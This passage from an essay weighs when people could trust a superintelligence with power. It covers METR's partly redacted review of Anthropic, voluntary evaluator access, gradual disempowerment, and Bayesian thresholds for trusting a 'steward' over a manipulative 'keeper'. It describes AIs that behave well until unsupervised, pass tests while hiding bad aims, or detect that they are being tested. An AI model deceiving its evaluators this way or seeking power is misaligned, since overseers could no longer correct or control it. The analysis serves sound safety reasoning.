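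A later review shows how much the public may still have to take on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also says this review was separate from the new arrangement for evaluators working inside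 the company.

Evaluators may not be fully independent either. Reuters notes that AI companies choose their own reviewers. They might not invite back an evaluator who was too critical. KSL reports that METR takes no payment for its work, but that companies have given it free use of their models.

Most of the commitments made in 2026 are voluntary.

| Measure | Who would be covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
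| Government review of leading models before release (June) | Developers that choose to take part | Voluntary |
| Evaluators with employee-like access (September and October) | Anthropic; OpenAI has promised the same | Voluntary |
| External auditors or evaluators, under a White House accord (September) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI | Voluntary |
| Legal duties on risk assessment, auditing, evaluators and speed of development (November) | Leading AI developers | Amodei's proposal |

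The June review comes from an executive order described in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports OpenAI's promise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies that signed the accord.

A company that gives evaluators access voluntarily could withdraw it just when they find something that would delay a profitable release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law could work because governments can still fine or close an AI company. They could not do the same to a superintelligence after the handover, so evaluators would have to find any sign of a manipulative keeper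 before then.

### Conduct with power and without it

One objection is that good conduct before the handover predicts little about conduct afterward, even if the AI isn't pretending. An official may be honest for twenty years under supervision, then start stealing when the audits stop, without having planned to. An AI might likewise sincerely expect to rule kindly and be wrong, because it has never held such power.

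An AI's good conduct alone is not enough reason to hand it power. People need to settle whether they can trust it beforehand, because if they waited to see how it ruled, they would find out too late. They could look for evidence that depends less on its present conduct, such as what its developers rewarded in training and what its internal computations respond to. The methods for gathering this evidence are still unreliable, and audits of current models often miss aims that researchers have planted in them.

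Bad conduct in a test can mislead people too. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has detected that it is in a simulation without real consequences. People could therefore reject a steward that had merely treated the test as a game. Given the stakes in the earlier example, that mistake would be much less harmful than accepting a keeper.

### Power that drains away

The timing argument seems to assume that people will decide at some point whether to hand over power. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people may never make such a decision. As Sharma and colleagues summarise this account of *gradual disempowerment*, AI becomes better than people at more and more jobs, including making the works that shape a culture. The economy and culture then depend less on people, so people have less influence over whether either serves human values.

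Sharma and colleagues think people will first have to compete with mixed teams of humans and AIs. If these teams win because they are more efficient, and the AI has distorted the values of the humans in them, more of the world's important work will drift away from what people care about, even if nobody seizes power.

Each step in handing over power may be too small to cause alarm. If people gave up 5% of their remaining influence every year, after twenty years they would have only 36% of what they started with. There are already strong incentives to keep going. According to Infobae, METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI assistance caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A company that gave up this help could quickly fall behind its competitors.

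Gradual change doesn't refute the timing argument, but it makes the argument harder to apply. If power isn't handed over in a single decision, people have to settle how far they trust an AI before each delegation that would be hard to undo. They could agree in advance on warning signs that don't depend on anyone noticing a dramatic moment. For example, they could agree to stop delegating if a region failed to run its hospitals for a month without AI, or if no human team could explain how the government had set its budget.

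Such limits would have to survive pressure from everyone who stood to gain by crossing them. A government that stopped at the agreed point might see its neighbours continue and grow richer. So the limits would probably need to apply to rival countries too, and each would want to check that the others were complying.

### The costs of waiting

People could die because the handover was delayed, if a steward would cure diseases that people can't. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He also fears that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first.

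People could get new medicines from an AI without handing over power. The AI could design a drug while doctors tested it and governments kept the power to switch the AI off. By delaying the handover, people would therefore miss only the extra good that a steward could do as a ruler, which may be much less than the good AI could do as a tool.

In the earlier example, a steward was worth 100 and a keeper −1,000. Suppose people would lose 5 by waiting a year. Waiting would be worthwhile if they could use the year to lower the chance of handing power to a keeper by more than about half a percentage point. But if they spent the year repeating a test that the same 90% of keepers could pass every time, they would lose the 5 and learn almost nothing.

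Amodei similarly thinks that slowing AI development to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In his November essay, he still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

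His critics doubt that slowing down somewhat is enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the safety standard Anthropic holds up to other companies "woefully inadequate". If thezvi is right, the extra time would help only if companies also raised that standard.

### Whether any evidence could be enough

Some people hold that no evidence could justify handing power to a superintelligence, because the loss would be permanent and could affect everyone who will ever live. The argument depends on how bad a keeper would be compared with how good a steward would be. If people would lose nothing by keeping power, and a keeper is L times as bad as a steward is good, they need to be more than L / (L + 1) confident that the superintelligence is a steward.

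The table shows what this would require of people who start out 90% confident that the AI is a steward. In this example, they use the test that 95% of stewards and 30% of keepers pass, and the AI passes every time.

| How many times as bad a keeper is | Confidence needed | Independent passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 11 |

Eleven tests would be enough only if they were independent. If just 1% of keepers were skilled enough to pass every test, no number of passes could multiply the odds that an AI is a steward by more than 100. That wouldn't be enough even if a keeper were only 1,000 times as bad. People would need a different kind of evidence that those keepers couldn't fake, such as a proof about how the AI made its decisions.

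Nobody has such a proof for any current system. So if a keeper would be even a thousand times as bad as a steward would be good, people should refuse to hand over power for now. This agrees with the timing argument, which is that people should keep power until they have enough evidence. Someone who thinks they will never have enough can accept the same argument and expect them to keep power permanently. Given his argument about freedom, Sparrow would refuse even a ruler that people knew to be kind.

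Evidence about whether an AI can be trusted would still matter if people refused to hand over power. Everyone able to build a superintelligence would have to keep refusing, and a single company or government that became confident too easily could decide for the rest. People would also still have to choose how much to delegate to AIs that they could correct, and a test too weak to justify giving an AI control of the world might justify letting it run a hospital for a year.
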